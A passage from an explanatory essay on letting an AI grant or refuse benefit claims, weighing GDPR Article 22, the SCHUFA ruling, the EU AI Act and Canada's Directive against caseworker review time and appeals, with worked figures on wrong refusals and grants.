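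The government amended the Directive in June 2025. Its summary of the changes in *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger senior accountability and better testing, but no change to the human role.

### Letting the AI refuse claims

Suppose the AI is confident that 2,000 of the claims now going to caseworkers should fail, and the office lets it refuse them without a caseworker's review. It wrongly refuses 20 of them.

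| | AI only grants | AI also refuses |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably needs an authorising law | Clearly needs an authorising law |
| UK, general rules | Allowed with safeguards, stricter for health data | The same |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Someone must be able to oversee the system | The same |
| Canada's Directive | Allowed at lower impact levels | A higher level is more likely, and at level II or above each refused claimant would be owed an explanation |
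| Claims for caseworkers | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Letting the AI grant claims but not refuse them changes the harm from its mistakes more than it changes the legal position. A wrong refusal can leave an eligible family unable to pay its rent. Under this design, if the AI fails to grant that family's claim, the family waits for a caseworker, who may still approve it. The public bears most of the cost of a wrong grant.

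But a grant can also harm the person who receives it. If she was not entitled to the money, the office may demand it back after she has spent it. A grant can also be too small. Suppose that 20 of the 60 wrong grants award £60 a week to someone entitled to £80. In effect, a machine has refused a quarter of each of these claims, although the office has written to tell the claimant that her claim succeeded. An office that wants to automate only favourable outcomes should therefore automate only awards of the full amount claimed.

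Leaving refusals to people also brings back underload, because the AI is right about 99 of every 100 claims it is confident should fail. If caseworkers approve those refusals by reflex, the office has in effect automated them. It could mix these claims, unmarked, with the 2,000 uncertain ones, but caseworkers would then have twice as many claims to review as they would if the AI refused the confident ones itself.

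### Careful review for some or brief review for all

If the office has 1,000 hours of caseworkers' time a month, it can spend six minutes on each of 10,000 claims, 15 minutes on each of 4,000, or 30 minutes on each of 2,000. Supporters of selective deferral can argue that six minutes of review gives claimants little protection, and that 15 minutes would protect those whose cases are doubtful. They can add that nominal review may not satisfy the law. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making*, which opposed an earlier British plan to abolish Article 22, argues that a properly defined Article 22 should prohibit decisions that an official merely rubber-stamps.

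The opposing view is that each person is owed a human judgment, however accurate the system is on average. According to the SCHUFA judgment, the agency scores someone by putting her in a group with similar characteristics and predicting that she will behave as the others did. A claimant can object that the office has judged her by other people's records, and that only a person who reads her file could notice why she differs. Deferral also improves the review of uncertain claims by taking reviewers away from claims the system is confident about. If she is one of the 20 people wrongly refused, she is harmed by that shift without benefiting from it.

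Article 22 gives this view some support, because none of its exceptions depends on accuracy. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a law that authorises automated decisions must provide for human intervention as well as measures to minimise errors. But the right to human judgment isn't absolute, because a contract or a statute can override it.

The two sides disagree less about grants than about refusals. Few people who are about to receive the full amount they claimed would prefer to wait for a caseworker, so the argument that claimants are owed a person's individual judgment is weak for grants. It is much stronger for refusals, but it requires a caseworker who actually considers the claim. Six minutes might be enough for that on a simple file. If reviewers only confirm the AI's answer, claimants don't get the judgment they are owed, and universal review can't be defended on the ground that it provides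 one.

### Review on appeal

Many laws try to make up for the lack of human review by letting people ask for a human decision afterwards. Green found such a right in 12 of 19 policies on solely automated decisions. The required arrangements can be modest. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurance customer who can phone and ask a person to reconsider.

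Unlike a confidence score, an appeal draws on the claimant's own knowledge. She may know that the AI used an old address or counted her brother's income as hers. The AI could fail to send such a case to a human reviewer because nothing in the file looked doubtful.

How many wrongful refusals appeals correct depends on how many wrongly refused people appeal. Suppose a quarter of the 20 wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 5 percent of the 1,980 rightly refused. The office gets 104 appeals, five of which deserve to succeed. If the reviewer recognises four of those five, 16 people remain wrongly refused.

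Whether appeals work better than review before the decision depends on how many errors the earlier review would have caught. If attentive caseworkers would have caught 12 of the 20 errors, appeals could match them only if at least 15 of the 20 people affected appealed. If caseworkers approving by reflex would have caught two, appeals would do better if at least three people appealed. The appeal reviewer could also start confirming refusals by reflex, since only about one appeal in 21 is well founded. However, new evidence from claimants would give her more to consider than the AI had.

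Green's count of policies that offer the right doesn't show how many people use it. A claimant has to understand the refusal, suspect that it is wrong and have the time and confidence to dispute it. Someone who is ill, reads the language poorly or has no adviser may be least able to do this, and may also need the money most. Canada's Directive requires an explanation with each denial at all but the lowest impact level. Explanations help, but some people will still be less able to use them than others.

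Appeals are even less effective at catching errors in claims that were granted. A claimant who receives £60 instead of £80 will complain only if she can work out the correct amount. Someone who gets money she isn't entitled to may not realise it, and has little reason to say so if she does. Random audits are the main way to find these errors, because they don't depend on anyone complaining.

The UK's rules for the police set a similar limit. The police may withhold the usual safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the automated decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A benefits office could likewise have caseworkers reconsider every automated refusal without waiting for an appeal. They would then have 2,000 more claims to read each month, 1,980 of which would need no correction.
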